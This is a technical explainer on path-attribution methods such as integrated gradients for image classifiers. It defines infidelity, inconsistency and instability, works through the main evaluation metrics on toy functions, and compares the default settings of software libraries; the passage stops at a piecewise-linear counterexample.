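# Infidelity, inconsistency and instability in path-attribution explanations of image classifiers

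## How path attribution explains an image classifier, and three ways it can fail

Path attribution methods explain the output of an image classifier, a neural network that scores a picture for each label it has learned. They start from a reference image, often plain black, change it gradually into the picture being explained, and add up how strongly each pixel moves the score along the way. The result is a map with one number for each pixel. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced the best-known of these methods, integrated gradients (IG), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* and applied it to image, text and chemistry models. Developers and doctors use such maps to see what a prediction is based on. The maps can fail by not matching how the model responds to its inputs (infidelity), by coming out differently when recomputed (inconsistency), or by changing a great deal when the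 picture has hardly changed (instability).

### Scores, gradients and maps

To a computer, a picture is a list of numbers, $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$, with one brightness value per pixel, or three if the picture is in colour. A classifier uses a function $F$ for each label to turn this list into a score. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, write $F_{\text{dog}}$ and $F_{\text{cat}}$ for functions that are high when the animal is in the picture and low when it is not. Sundararajan and colleagues take the score to be a probability between 0 and 1. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the field, instead use the logit, the raw number that the network's last step converts into a probability. The two scores can give different maps, because a probability close to 1 can barely increase even when the logit increases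 a lot.

The gradient of $F$ is the list of its partial derivatives $\partial F/\partial x_i$. Each one is the rate at which the score would change if pixel $i$ became slightly brighter and all the others stayed as they were. An attribution map instead gives each pixel a value for how much it contributed to the score this picture received. A positive value means that the pixel raised the score, and a negative value means that it lowered it.

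A map made from the gradient alone can miss an input's contribution to the score. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with a function of one input, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$, a standard component of neural networks, is the larger of $z$ and 0. The function rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and is flat after that. At $x = 2$ its gradient is zero, so a gradient map attributes none of the score to the input, even though the input alone produced it. A method that attributes the score correctly must also collect gradients between 0 and 1, where the function rises.

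### The path integral

Doing so requires a starting point. The baseline $x'$ is a reference image that stands for missing information, and a path $\gamma$ leads from it to the input $x$ as a parameter $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1, so that $\gamma(0) = x'$ and $\gamma(1) = x$. The attribution of pixel $i$ is then

$$A_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\gamma(\alpha))}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{d\gamma_i(\alpha)}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha .$$

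The first factor is how sensitive the score is to pixel $i$ at that point of the path, and the second is the rate at which the pixel's value changes. Their product is the pixel's share of the change in score at that instant.

Integrated gradients uses the straight line $\gamma(\alpha) = x' + \alpha(x - x')$. With a black baseline this amounts to fading the picture in from darkness. Every pixel moves at the constant speed $x_i - x'_i$, which therefore comes out of the integral:

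$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

In the one-input example above, with baseline 0 and input 2, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second half, so IG gives $2 \times \tfrac12 = 1$, the full score.

Nobody can solve this integral exactly for a real network. In practice one replaces it by a Riemann sum, taking the gradient at $m$ evenly spaced points and averaging:

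$$\mathrm{IG}_i \approx (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F\!\left(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\right)}{\partial x_i} .$$

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5% of the integral, though a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) describes 200 steps from a black image as standard practice.

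### The axioms, and what they leave open

Sundararajan and colleagues defended their formula with axioms, properties that any reasonable division of credit ought to have. Many of these axioms come from the economics of cost sharing. They did not rely on experiments because, they write, no test they could think of could separate the effects of unnatural test images, a faulty model and a faulty attribution method.

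- Completeness: the attributions add up to the score at the input minus the score at the baseline, $F(x) - F(x')$.
- Linearity: if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.
- Dummy: a pixel on which the score never depends gets zero.
- Symmetry: if swapping two pixels never changes the score, and the two have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they get equal credit.
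- Implementation invariance: two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions, however differently their engineers built them.

Completeness is the axiom that users can check. If the computed attributions do not add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, Sundararajan and colleagues advise using more steps in the Riemann sum. The axiom follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, since the shares at each instant add up to the change in score at that instant, provided the gradient exists at almost every point of the path.

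A function of two inputs shows how much the choice of path can change the attribution. Let $F(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$, with the input at $(1, 1)$, where the score is 1. The partial derivative with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2$, and the partial derivative with respect to $x_2$ is $x_1$. On the straight path from the baseline $(0, 0)$, both inputs equal $\alpha$, so each receives $\int_0^1 \alpha\,d\alpha = \tfrac12$, and the attribution is $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$. Another path from the same baseline increases $x_1$ from 0 to 1 first, then $x_2$. While $x_1$ increases, $x_2$ is still 0, so the score does not change and $x_1$ receives 0. While $x_2$ increases, $x_1$ is already 1, so $x_2$ receives the entire score, and the attribution is $(0, 1)$. Lerma and Lucas interpret this geometrically. If the path is drawn in the unit square with $x_1$ on the horizontal axis and $x_2$ on the vertical axis, the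 attribution to $x_1$ is the area under the path and the attribution to $x_2$ is the area above it. The straight path is the diagonal, which cuts the square in half, while the second path follows the bottom edge and then the right side, so it has no area under it.

Changing the baseline has a similar effect. Sarpong and Commey start the straight path at $(1, 0)$, so that only $x_2$ changes along it, and again obtain $(0, 1)$. They regard this answer and the even split as equally valid because they compare the input with different baselines. All three attributions sum to 1, so we cannot use completeness to choose between them.

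The product also shows the error that the Riemann sum introduces. On the straight path from $(0, 0)$, the formula above gives each input $(m+1)/(2m)$ instead of one half. With 20 steps, each input gets 0.525 and the total is 1.05, an error of 5%. Using 200 steps reduces the total to 1.005.

Linearity, dummy and implementation invariance hold for every path, so, like completeness, they don't help us choose one. Symmetry rules out some paths. From $(0, 0)$ the two inputs are interchangeable and deserve equal credit, so we can't move one before the other. From $(1, 0)$ they start at different values, and the axiom does not apply. Sundararajan and colleagues nevertheless claimed that IG is the only path method that preserves symmetry. Lerma and Lucas refuted this with a rule that draws a straight line when two inputs agree at both ends and a curve when they do not. They call the counterexample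 artificial and see no reason to give up straight lines because of it, but it invalidates the proof. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, repair the claim by adding a scaling axiom, under which converting an input from Fahrenheit to Celsius must not change its credit. Together with symmetry, this axiom singles out IG among paths on which no input reverses direction.

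The 2017 paper also claimed too much when it used a theorem about cost sharing to argue that only path methods satisfy the other four axioms. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, point out that the theorem concerns costs that never fall as demand grows, whereas a classifier's score can fall as a pixel brightens. They restore the result by adding an axiom that forbids negative credit whenever the score never falls on the way from baseline to input. The restored result still allows averages over many paths, which can disagree with IG. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with baseline $(0, 0)$ and input $(1, 3)$, IG gives all the credit to $x_1$, the input that limits the score. The Shapley value, which averages over every order of switching the inputs on one at a time, gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that a preference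 for either answer is somewhat subjective.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* that, once the path is fixed, the path integral is the only way to divide the credit that satisfies a short list of axioms. They treat the choice of path as a separate question and call completeness "necessary but not sufficient". The baseline must also be chosen before the axioms are applied. A map can therefore pass every check in the list above and still depend on a path and a baseline that its user may never have seen.

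### Infidelity, inconsistency and instability

What separates the three faults is what one varies and what one holds fixed.

To test for infidelity, we compute one map and keep it fixed while we alter the input pixels, for instance by blanking some of them out. We then compare the change in the model's score with the change expected from the map. The map is unfaithful if pixels with large attributions have little effect on the score, or if pixels with small attributions have a large effect.

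Inconsistency means that repeated runs of the procedure on the same image produce different maps. The runs may differ in the random seed, the sample of baselines or paths, the number of steps, or the random start from which the network was retrained. A review of pathology tools, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), warns that IG is reproducible only if everyone uses the same baseline and step settings.

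An explanation is unstable if the map changes a lot when the image changes too slightly to alter the prediction. The model and all the settings of the explanation stay fixed. Myana and colleagues trace this instability to the irregular gradients of neural networks, which can differ widely between two images that look identical to a person.

Other researchers draw similar distinctions under different names. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a systematic review of how researchers evaluate explanations, lists correctness, consistency and continuity among its twelve properties of a good explanation. It uses "completeness" to mean how much of the model's behaviour an explanation covers, which differs from the completeness axiom above.

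IG shows that inconsistency and instability are distinct, because it can be unstable without being inconsistent. With a fixed baseline and a fixed number of steps, the method contains no randomness, so two runs on the same image and network agree apart from rounding. Yet the map can still change sharply when the image changes slightly. For example, if $F(x_1, x_2) = \max(x_1, x_2)$ and the baseline is $(0, 0)$, IG returns $(1, 0)$ at the input $(1, 0.99)$, because the first pixel is larger all along the path. At $(0.99, 1)$ it returns $(0, 1)$. The score is 1 in both cases and neither pixel has changed by more than a hundredth, but all the credit has moved from the first pixel to the second. Lundstrom and colleagues prove that there may be no limit on how fast IG changes as the input changes if the network contains ReLU or max functions, as most image classifiers do. A limit does exist if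 the gradient varies smoothly.

Passing one test is also little evidence that an explanation will pass the others. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) reports an experiment on 184 images with a detector of AI-generated pictures. Its controls were constant maps, which are the same for every image and so contain no information about any of them. Slight noise in the input reordered the pixels of the gradient-based maps, including IG, almost arbitrarily, while the controls were perfectly stable because they do not depend on the input. The controls also beat IG on infidelity, which measures the gap between predicted and actual effects and should be low. IG scored 3.31, and the controls scored roughly 1.1 to 1.2.

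### What a faulty map costs its user

In one of the first applications, Sundararajan and colleagues ran IG on a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, from photographs of the eye. The map was positive around the rims of lesions and negative inside them, and they concluded that the network responds to the boundary of a lesion. They suggested that specialists could use such maps to decide borderline cases. The reliability of their conclusion depends on how faithfully the map reflects what the network uses. If the network relied on something else, a specialist who saw the lesions highlighted would trust the network for the wrong reason.

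*Improving diabetic retinopathy screening using artificial intelligence* (Pinto, Olazarán and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that general practitioners at the University Hospital of Navarre in Spain have used in routine screening since July 2020. When the system recommends sending a patient to an ophthalmologist because of retinopathy, it highlights the lesions it has detected on the photograph. The doctors agreed with at least 94.6% of its recommendations not to refer, but with between 23.4% and 86.6% of its recommendations to refer, depending on the doctor. Highlights that shifted with the camera's noise would be a poor guide to whether a patient should be referred.

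Such help can also mislead. The review *Explainable Deep Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis* summarises a study in which ophthalmologists graded retinopathy more accurately overall when they saw IG heatmaps beside the model's predictions than when they worked unaided or saw the predictions alone. But the assistance made them less accurate for patients without the disease, plausibly because a heatmap always has a brightest spot, even when the image shows no disease.

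The other main use is to catch a model that is right for a bad reason. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays, copying the approach of published systems. The networks lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals. To find out why, they computed maps with Expected Gradients, a path method that averages IG over baselines drawn from the training images. The maps often highlighted the edges of the image and the laterality markers, the small letters that mark left and right, which looked different in the positive and negative collections. DeGrave and colleagues then swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray, which changed the predictions significantly more than swapping random patches of the same size.

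The swap mattered because the maps alone could not have settled the question. An unfaithful map might have led auditors to the wrong part of the X-ray, or highlighted only the lungs while the network was relying on the letters. Since Expected Gradients samples its baselines, an auditor who runs it only once also cannot tell whether a faintly highlighted marker reflects the network or the random sample of baselines.

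## How each failure is measured, worked on a function of four inputs

With only four inputs, one can work out every measure by hand. Take

$$f(x_1, x_2, x_3, x_4) = 3x_1 + x_2 + 2x_3x_4$$

as a stand-in for a classifier. The input is $(1,1,1,1)$, where the score is 6, and the baseline is $(0,0,0,0)$, where it is 0. IG gives the map $(3,1,1,1)$. The first two inputs get what their own terms contribute, and $x_3$ and $x_4$ share the 2 that comes from their product. A second map, $(1,3,1,1)$, has the first two values the wrong way round. It also adds up to 6, so a check of completeness cannot expose it, but a measure of fidelity should.

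### MuFidelity

Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, test a map by removing several inputs at once. If the map is faithful, the score should drop in proportion to the summed attributions of the inputs removed. For a map $A$ and subsets $S$ of a fixed size $k$, MuFidelity is

$$\mu_F = \underset{|S|=k}{\operatorname{corr}}\left(\sum_{i\in S} A_i,\;\; F(x) - F(x_{S\to x'})\right),$$

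where $x_{S\to x'}$ is the input with the members of $S$ set to their baseline values and the rest left alone. The result lies between $-1$ and 1, and higher is better.

Four inputs form six pairs, so for $k=2$ we can use every subset.

| Pair set to zero | Drop in score | Sum of IG values | Sum in the wrong map |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1, x_2$ | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| $x_1, x_3$ | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| $x_1, x_4$ | 5 | 4 | 2 |
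| $x_2, x_3$ | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| $x_2, x_4$ | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| $x_3, x_4$ | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two lists follow a straight line, is 0.905 between the drops and the IG sums. For the wrong map it is $-0.302$.

IG scores below 1 because $x_3$ and $x_4$ interact. Setting $x_3$ to zero makes their product zero and lowers the output by 2, although IG gives $x_3$ only 1. Setting $x_4$ to zero as well lowers the output no further. A map with one number per input cannot reproduce this pattern, and a least-squares fit to the six drops shows that no such map can score above 0.905 on these pairs. A score below 1 may therefore come from interactions inside the model rather than from a poor map.

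The score depends on the subset size. Removing single inputs gives IG a score of 0.816, and removing three at a time gives it 0.943. The wrong map's score also rises, from $-0.816$ to exactly 0, so it is penalized less with large subsets here.

The score also depends on the value that replaces the removed inputs. If we set them to 0.5 instead of 0, IG's score on pairs becomes 0.928, although the map is unchanged. In an image, 0 isn't always black. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026), which compares fifteen attribution methods on nine metrics, including MuFidelity, stores pixel values on a scale from $-1$ to 1, where 0 is mid-grey.

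A real image has too many subsets to try them all, so researchers test a random sample. Bhatt and colleagues concede that the resulting estimate may be inaccurate. Readers therefore need to know how many subsets were sampled, as well as their size and the replacement value.

### Spearman monotonicity and its namesake

Spearman monotonicity is based on removing one input at a time, and it compares orderings instead of amounts. Let $e_i$ be the effect on the output of losing input $i$. The measure is Spearman's rank correlation between the sizes of the attributions and these effects:

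$$\rho_S\big((|A_1|, \dots, |A_n|),\; (e_1, \dots, e_n)\big).$$

To compute it, we replace each number by its rank in its own list, give tied numbers the average of their ranks, and take the Pearson correlation of the ranks. In the example, setting each input to zero in turn lowers the score by 3, 1, 2 and 2. With rank 1 as the smallest, these effects have ranks 4, 1, 2.5 and 2.5, and the IG values have ranks 4, 2, 2 and 2. The correlation is 0.816. It is below 1 because IG gives $x_2$ the same value as $x_3$ and $x_4$, although setting either of those to zero lowers the score twice as much. The correlation for the wrong map is $-0.816$.

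The formula uses absolute values, so a wrong sign does not change the score. The map $(-3,-1,-1,-1)$, which presents every input as evidence against the class, also scores 0.816, but its MuFidelity is $-0.905$.

Setting inputs to zero is a simplification of the original definition. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez (2020), in *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability*, start from the idea that an input is important if the prediction would be imprecise without knowledge of its value. They hold the other inputs fixed, let $x_i$ vary over its possible values, and average the resulting error:

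$$e_i = \int \ell\big(F(x),\, F(x_1,\dots,x_i = t,\dots,x_n)\big)\, p(t)\, dt .$$

Here $\ell$ is a loss function, which turns the gap between two outputs into a penalty, and $p$ is the distribution of values the input might take. That distribution may be independent of the other inputs or depend on them. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez accept either, depending on whether the explanation should be true to the model or to the data.

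With a squared loss and values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the four expected losses are 3, $\tfrac13$, $\tfrac43$ and $\tfrac43$. Their order is unchanged, so IG still scores 0.816. The two versions can differ when an input affects the score nonlinearly. Suppose an input $x$, currently equal to 1, contributes $4x(1-x)$ to the score. This term is 0 at both $x=1$ and $x=0$, so setting the input to zero has no effect, but the expected squared loss is about 0.53 because the term rises to 1 in between.

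Current software uses a third version. *DocXEval* (2026), an evaluation of explanations for document-reading models, correlates the attributions of feature groups with the variance of the output when those groups change. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) describes the same computation in Quantus, a widely used toolkit for evaluating explanations. In the four-input example, the variances again have the same order, and the score stays at 0.816.

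A different metric, "monotonicity", has almost the same name. It belongs to AIX360, an explanation toolkit presented in *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya et al., 2019). The test starts at the baseline, restores the inputs with positive attributions one at a time, from least to most important, and checks that the class probability keeps rising. According to AIX360's *Metrics* documentation, the result is true or false rather than a correlation.

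IG passes this test if the score is allowed to stay level. Restoring $x_2$, $x_3$, $x_4$ and then $x_1$ takes the score from 0 to 1, 1, 3 and 6. The wrong map also passes, with the score going from 0 to 3, 3, 5 and 6. Every order passes, because raising an input from 0 to 1 never lowers $f$. A reader who sees "monotonicity" in a results table needs to check which of the two metrics it refers to.

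### The infidelity score

MuFidelity and Spearman monotonicity both ignore the overall scale of a map. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, replaced the correlation with a mean squared error, partly because it is easier to optimise and partly to allow more kinds of perturbation than setting inputs to a single baseline. Their infidelity score is

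$$\mathrm{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_{I}\left[\Big(I^{\top}\Phi - \big(F(x) - F(x-I)\big)\Big)^2\right],$$

where $I$ is a random perturbation subtracted from the input and $\Phi$ is the explanation. The first term is the drop that the explanation predicts, the second is the drop that occurs, and lower scores are better.

On the six pairs, the IG sums miss the drops by 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0, so the infidelity score is $4/6 = 0.667$. If we double the map to $(6,2,2,2)$, the infidelity score rises to $40/6 = 6.67$ but MuFidelity stays at 0.905, because it measures whether larger sums go with larger drops, not whether the sums equal the drops. A doubled map is acceptable to a developer who only wants to know which regions matter, but it misleads someone who reads an attribution of 0.2 as a fifth of a point of the score.

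As written, the formula suits what Yeh and colleagues call local explanations, such as a gradient, which must be multiplied by a change in the input to give a change in score. IG has already multiplied by $x_i - x'_i$, so the formula multiplies by an input change a second time. For the one-input model $3x$ at $x=2$ with baseline 0, IG correctly gives 6. Multiplying that by the perturbation of 2 predicts a drop of 12 where the true drop is 6, so a perfect map gets a squared error of 36. *Captum* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2020), which describes an explanation library for PyTorch, avoids this by letting $I$ be a list of ones and zeros that marks the removed inputs. The calculation on the six pairs follows that convention.

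The map with the lowest infidelity score depends on the choice of perturbation. Sarpong and Commey describe it as a least-squares solution. For the six pairs, it is $(\tfrac{10}{3}, \tfrac43, \tfrac43, \tfrac43)$, with a score of 0.222. Its entries add up to 7.33 instead of 6, so it breaks completeness. Yeh and colleagues prove that if the perturbation always removes all four inputs together, having the lowest score is equivalent to satisfying completeness, so IG and the wrong map both get a perfect 0. Very small changes to one input at a time favour the gradient, which is $(3,1,2,2)$ here, and a certain weighting of all subsets favours the Shapley value, which agrees with IG in this example.

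For images, Yeh and colleagues recommend removing square patches, because removing a few scattered pixels loses little information when their neighbours remain. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* follows this advice but notes that every choice of perturbation has its own bias, and it interprets its scores only as results under that protocol.

Infidelity scores also depend on the size of the perturbation. Kokhlikyan and colleagues computed them for IG on six film reviews, with random noise of scale 0.03, and all six were 0.00. Slight noise barely changes the output, and a map with moderate values predicts barely any change, so the squared difference can round to zero even if the map is poor.

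Some software removes the sensitivity to scale. Captum's *Metrics*, the library's documentation, offers an option that multiplies the predicted drops by a constant before comparing them with the actual ones. Writing $p$ for a predicted drop and $d$ for an actual drop, the constant is

$$\beta = \frac{\mathbb{E}[p\,d]}{\mathbb{E}[p^2]} .$$

For IG on the six pairs, $\beta$ is 1.2, and scaling the map by it lowers the infidelity score from 0.667 to 0.267. The doubled map has $\beta = 0.6$ and ends at the same score. The map with every sign reversed also ends at 0.267, because $\beta$ can be negative.

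| Map | MuFidelity | Spearman monotonicity | Infidelity score | Infidelity score, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG, $(3,1,1,1)$ | 0.905 | 0.816 | 0.667 | 0.267 |
| IG doubled, $(6,2,2,2)$ | 0.905 | 0.816 | 6.67 | 0.267 |
| IG with signs reversed | $-0.905$ | 0.816 | 48.7 | 0.267 |
| Wrong map, $(1,3,1,1)$ | $-0.302$ | $-0.816$ | 3.33 | 3.29 |
| Gradient, $(3,1,2,2)$ | 0.739 | 1 | 0.667 | 0.56 |
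| Constant map, 1.5 for each input | undefined | undefined | 1.67 | 1.22 |

The wrong map and the constant map both have lower infidelity scores than the doubled IG map, even though the doubled map orders the inputs exactly as IG does. The correlations are undefined for the constant map because its values are all the same. IG scores better than the gradient on MuFidelity but worse on Spearman monotonicity. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove this kind of reversal for other pairs of measures in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*.

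Infidelity is measured in the squared units of the classifier's score, so the same map can get a large value for logits and a tiny one for probabilities. Infidelity scores from two papers are not comparable unless the outputs and perturbations match.

### Insertion and deletion scores

Insertion and deletion scores use a map only to put the pixels in order. For the deletion score, one removes pixels from the picture step by step, starting with the highest attribution, and records the classifier's score after each step. A good ordering makes the score fall quickly, leaving a small area under the curve. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, write it as an average over $L$ steps,

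$$\mathrm{Del} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{k=1}^{L} F(x_k),$$

where $x_k$ is the picture without its $k$ highest-ranked pixels. The insertion score is the same average when one starts from a blank or blurred picture and restores the highest-ranked pixels first. Lower is better for deletion and higher is better for insertion.

IG ranks $x_1$ first and the other three inputs equal. If we break ties in numerical order, the successive scores during deletion are 3, 2, 0 and 0, which average 1.25. With the wrong map, we remove $x_2$ first, and the scores are 5, 2, 0 and 0, which average 1.75. Insertion gives an average of 4.25 for IG (3, 4, 4, 6) and 3.75 for the wrong map (1, 4, 4, 6). Both measures favour IG. The result also depends on how we break ties, since removing $x_3$ straight after $x_1$, and $x_4$ last, would improve IG's deletion score to 1.0.

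Changes that preserve the order of the map's values don't affect these scores, so doubling the map or raising the 3 to 300 would leave them the same. Myana and colleagues plotted the scores of individual images for several attribution methods on six networks and found that the middle halves of the distributions overlapped substantially. They attribute the overlap to the measures' dependence on rank alone, which means that maps with very different magnitudes and amounts of noise can get similar scores.

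A colour image has three attributions per pixel, one for each channel, and one must combine them before ranking the pixels. Gevaert and colleagues average them, while *FRInGe* (2026), which evaluates a path method, takes the largest absolute value. A pixel with attributions 0.5, $-0.5$ and 0 would score 0 by the first rule, but by the second it would score 0.5 and might rank near the top.

The experimenter also chooses how many pixels to remove. Gevaert and colleagues stop after deleting 15% of the pixels, because the picture looks less and less like the network's training images as more are deleted. *FRInGe* replaces each deleted pixel with its value in a blurred copy of the picture.

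Some papers report insertion minus deletion as a single number. In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026), IG has an insertion score of 0.519 and a deletion score of 0.140 on the classifier ResNet-18, a difference of 0.379. On the classifier VGG16, the difference is 0.526. Since the difference varies with the classifier, it can be used to rank maps for one classifier but not to rate IG in general.

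### Max-sensitivity

To measure instability, one has to recompute the map on altered inputs. Yeh and colleagues define max-sensitivity as the largest change in the map within a radius $r$ of the input:

$$\mathrm{SENS}_{\max} = \max_{\|y-x\|\le r} \|A(y) - A(x)\| .$$

The double bars inside the maximum measure the length of a list of numbers, usually as the square root of the sum of squares.

For the four-input function with a zero baseline, IG at any input is $(3x_1,\, x_2,\, x_3x_4,\, x_3x_4)$. If each input may move by at most 0.02, the map changes most when all four rise from 1 to 1.02. The attributions then rise by 0.06, 0.02, 0.0404 and 0.0404, so max-sensitivity is about 0.085. Kokhlikyan and colleagues divide by the length of the original map, here 3.46, which gives about 0.025. Without such a division, doubling every attribution in a map would double its max-sensitivity.

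The function $\max(x_1, x_2)$ is far less stable. Its IG map changes from $(1, 0)$ at the input $(1, 0.99)$ to $(0, 1)$ at $(0.99, 1)$, although the two inputs lie within the same radius of each other. The change has length 1.41, which is more than the original map's length of 1.

In practice, one draws random points within the radius and keeps the largest change found, so the estimate can be too low but never too high. For $\max(x_1,x_2)$, about 28% of random points within 0.02 of $(1, 0.99)$ change which input is larger, so ten draws would all miss the jump about one time in 27. In an image with 150,000 input values, the directions that cause a large change may be so rare that random draws almost never find one.

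Max-sensitivity, as Yeh and colleagues define it, does not require the prediction to stay the same. But a map ought to change if the model assigns the altered picture to a different class. Bhatt and colleagues therefore compare the input only with neighbours that have the same output, which fits the definition of instability more closely. However, they take these neighbours from the dataset, and a small radius around a photograph may contain no others. They also define an average version, which is less affected by a single extreme draw.

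Because a constant map scores a perfect 0, Yeh and colleagues pair max-sensitivity with the infidelity score.

### Comparing two maps directly

Measuring inconsistency involves changing only one thing between runs, such as the random seed, and comparing every pair of resulting maps, so ten runs give 45 pairs. The same comparisons measure instability when one map comes from the original picture and the other from the altered picture.

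The Spearman correlation of pixel scores is computed by ranking the pixels in each map and correlating the two sets of ranks. Unlike Spearman monotonicity, it doesn't require removing pixels or running the model again. Between the IG map and the wrong map of the example, it is $-0.333$. It gives every pixel equal weight, so if a photograph's maps have a large, faint background, random reordering there can lower the correlation even when the bright regions coincide. One also has to choose whether to rank the signed scores or their absolute values.

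Top-$k$ overlap ignores the background. If $T_k(A)$ is the set of the $k$ highest pixels in map $A$, the overlap between maps $A$ and $B$ is

$$\frac{|T_k(A)\cap T_k(B)|}{k} .$$

For $k=1$, the IG map and the wrong map have an overlap of 0, because one has its highest value at $x_1$ and the other at $x_2$. Both the overlap and the level expected by chance depend on $k$. If $k$ is a tenth of the number of pixels, two unrelated maps share about a tenth of their top pixels, so an overlap of 0.1 would be no better than chance.

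The structural similarity index, or SSIM, comes from the study of image quality. It treats the maps as pictures and compares their brightness, contrast and pattern within small windows:

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(A,B) = \frac{(2\mu_A\mu_B + c_1)(2\sigma_{AB} + c_2)}{(\mu_A^2+\mu_B^2+c_1)(\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+c_2)} .$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of a window, $\sigma^2$ is its variance, $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two windows, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small constants that prevent division by zero. The final score is the average over all windows, and identical maps score 1. If we treat the four inputs as a single window and set the constants to zero, comparing the IG map with the wrong map gives a score of $-0.333$.

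Unlike the other two measures, SSIM depends on the scale of the maps. Between IG and its doubled copy, the rank correlation and the top-1 overlap are both 1, but SSIM is 0.64. Rescaling each map to a common range first, as plotting software often does, would bring SSIM back to 1. An SSIM value therefore needs a note on the rescaling as well as the window size.

None of these comparisons corrects for movement of the image. If an alteration shifts the photograph by one pixel, a map that follows the object perfectly will shift too, and a pixel-by-pixel comparison will count that shift as a difference. Noise and slight changes in brightness avoid the problem because they don't move the object.

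### Names and default settings in the software

Most researchers take these measures from software libraries, which use different names for them. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022), a survey of the formulas, found papers using the same term for different quantities and different terms for the same quantity. For example, *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods* (2023) notes that "pixel flipping" and "deletion" name the same procedure. The table covers the libraries Xplique, Quantus and Captum, with default settings except where it mentions the Quantus tutorial.

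| Measure | Name and library | Settings |
|---|---|---|
| MuFidelity | `MuFidelity`, Xplique | 200 subsets, each covering 20% of a 9 × 9 grid; replacement value 0 |
| MuFidelity | `FaithfulnessCorrelation`, Quantus | 100 subsets of 224 pixels; black |
| Spearman monotonicity | `MonotonicityCorrelation`, Quantus | Tutorial: groups of 3,136 pixels; 10 random replacements each |
| Monotonicity of Arya and colleagues | `Monotonicity`, Quantus | Tutorial: 224 pixels per step; black |
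| Infidelity score | `Infidelity`, Quantus | 10 samples; square patches of size 4; black |
| Infidelity score | `infidelity`, Captum | 10 samples; the user supplies the perturbation |
| Deletion | `PixelFlipping`, Quantus | Tutorial: 224 pixels per step; black |
| Max-sensitivity | `MaxSensitivity`, Quantus | 200 samples; Gaussian noise with its bound set to 0.2 |
| Max-sensitivity | `sensitivity_max`, Captum | 10 samples; each value moves by at most 0.02 |

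Xplique and Quantus implement MuFidelity very differently. Xplique cuts the picture into 81 squares and blanks about 16 of them at a time, enough to hide a large part of an object. The type of correlation it uses is unspecified. Quantus uses the Pearson correlation and blanks 224 single pixels, less than half a per cent of a picture 224 pixels wide and high. By default, it also divides each map by its maximum. This is harmless for a correlation but would change an infidelity score, and Quantus leaves the division off for that measure.

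The library's tutorial shows the effect of such small subsets. It applies IG to ResNet-18 and prints twenty scores. With Quantus's default settings, MuFidelity ranged from $-0.22$ to 0.22, with an average near zero and a standard deviation of about 0.10, as expected from correlating 100 pairs of unrelated numbers. These scores may reflect the tiny subsets and the small sample as much as the quality of the maps. For the same maps, Spearman monotonicity, computed from only 16 groups of pixels per picture, ranged from $-0.66$ to 0.92, and the test of Arya and colleagues returned "true" every time.

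For max-sensitivity, Quantus has an option that returns "not a number" instead of a score if the noise changes the prediction, but it is off by default. Anyone who wants to measure instability rather than the map's response to a new prediction has to switch it on.

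## A two-piece function on which complete attributions rank the wrong input first

One can judge an attribution map by comparing it with the effect of changing the input, whether the change is large, such as blanking a pixel, or small, such as slightly brightening it. In *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) present a function of two inputs for which large and small changes give opposite rankings of the inputs. IG's ranking is wrong for anyone who wants to know the effect of a small change.

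### The counterexample

The function is

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \begin{cases} x_1 + 3x_2 & \text{if both inputs are at most } 1,\\ 3x_1 + x_2 & \text{if both inputs exceed } 1,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

and the baseline is $(0,0)$. It is piecewise linear, which means that within each region the output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant (here zero). A ReLU network is piecewise linear too, with a new region wherever one of its ReLUs switches on or off.

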